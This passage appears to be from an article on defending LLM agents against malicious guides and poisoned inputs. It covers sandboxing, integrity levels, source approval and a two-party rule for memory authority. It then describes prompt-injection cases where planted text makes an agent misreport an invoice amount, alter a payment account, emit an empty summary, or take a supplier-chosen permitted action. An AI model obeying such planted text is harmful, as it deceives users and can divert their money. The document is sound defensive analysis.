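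One defense is to limit the agent's permissions so that a bad guide can't do much harm. The agent could follow the guide in a disposable environment that contains no passwords and can reach only the package registry. If the guide turns out to be malicious, the user can delete the environment. But under Biba's rule, the program the agent builds from the guide keeps the guide's low integrity level, so it would need a separate check before being moved to a machine that matters.

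A company can also raise the level of particular sources. Someone reads the guide, approves that exact version by its hash, and lets agents treat it as a company file. This works for guides that many agents use, but a person can't review every page an agent finds in a search. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes raising a memory's authority only when at least two independent parties support it. The parties must be separate organisations or use separately authenticated channels, so that one attacker can't pose as both.

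When neither approach is practical and the task is worth the risk, the user can accept the risk openly. The agent would show which page it would follow, who controls that page and what the agent could reach if the page were malicious, and the system would record the user's decision. Developers already take a similar risk whenever they install a package whose code they haven't read, usually without a warning. Accepting the risk makes sense on a spare laptop, but much less so on a machine that holds publishing credentials.

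### False information that fits the plan

Containment limits actions, but a page can do harm without causing any unexpected action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an invoice for $500. An attacker plants an instruction to report $50 instead. The agent still reads the invoice and writes a summary, as the user asked, so checking its actions does not reveal the attack.

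The same can happen with a planned payment if the text changes the account number and no rule requires that number to come from a trusted source. CaMeL and FIDES can enforce such a rule for a payment, but not for most of the words in a summary. Instructions in an email could make FIDES's quarantined model produce an empty summary, for example, and the agent would send it. Costa and colleagues suggest also requiring the message text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of ordinary emails.

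False information can also influence which permitted action an agent takes. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to look up a supplier's payment history if the supplier's latest message concerns an overdue invoice. The supplier can cause the lookup by writing "invoice overdue" or prevent it by writing "already settled". The task allows both outcomes, and the command contains no untrusted text, so a system that tracks only where the data in a command came from would miss the supplier's influence.

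A person could catch some of these errors by comparing the figure with another record, such as the original order. Putting a link to the invoice beside the figure would also help, but only if the reader opened it.
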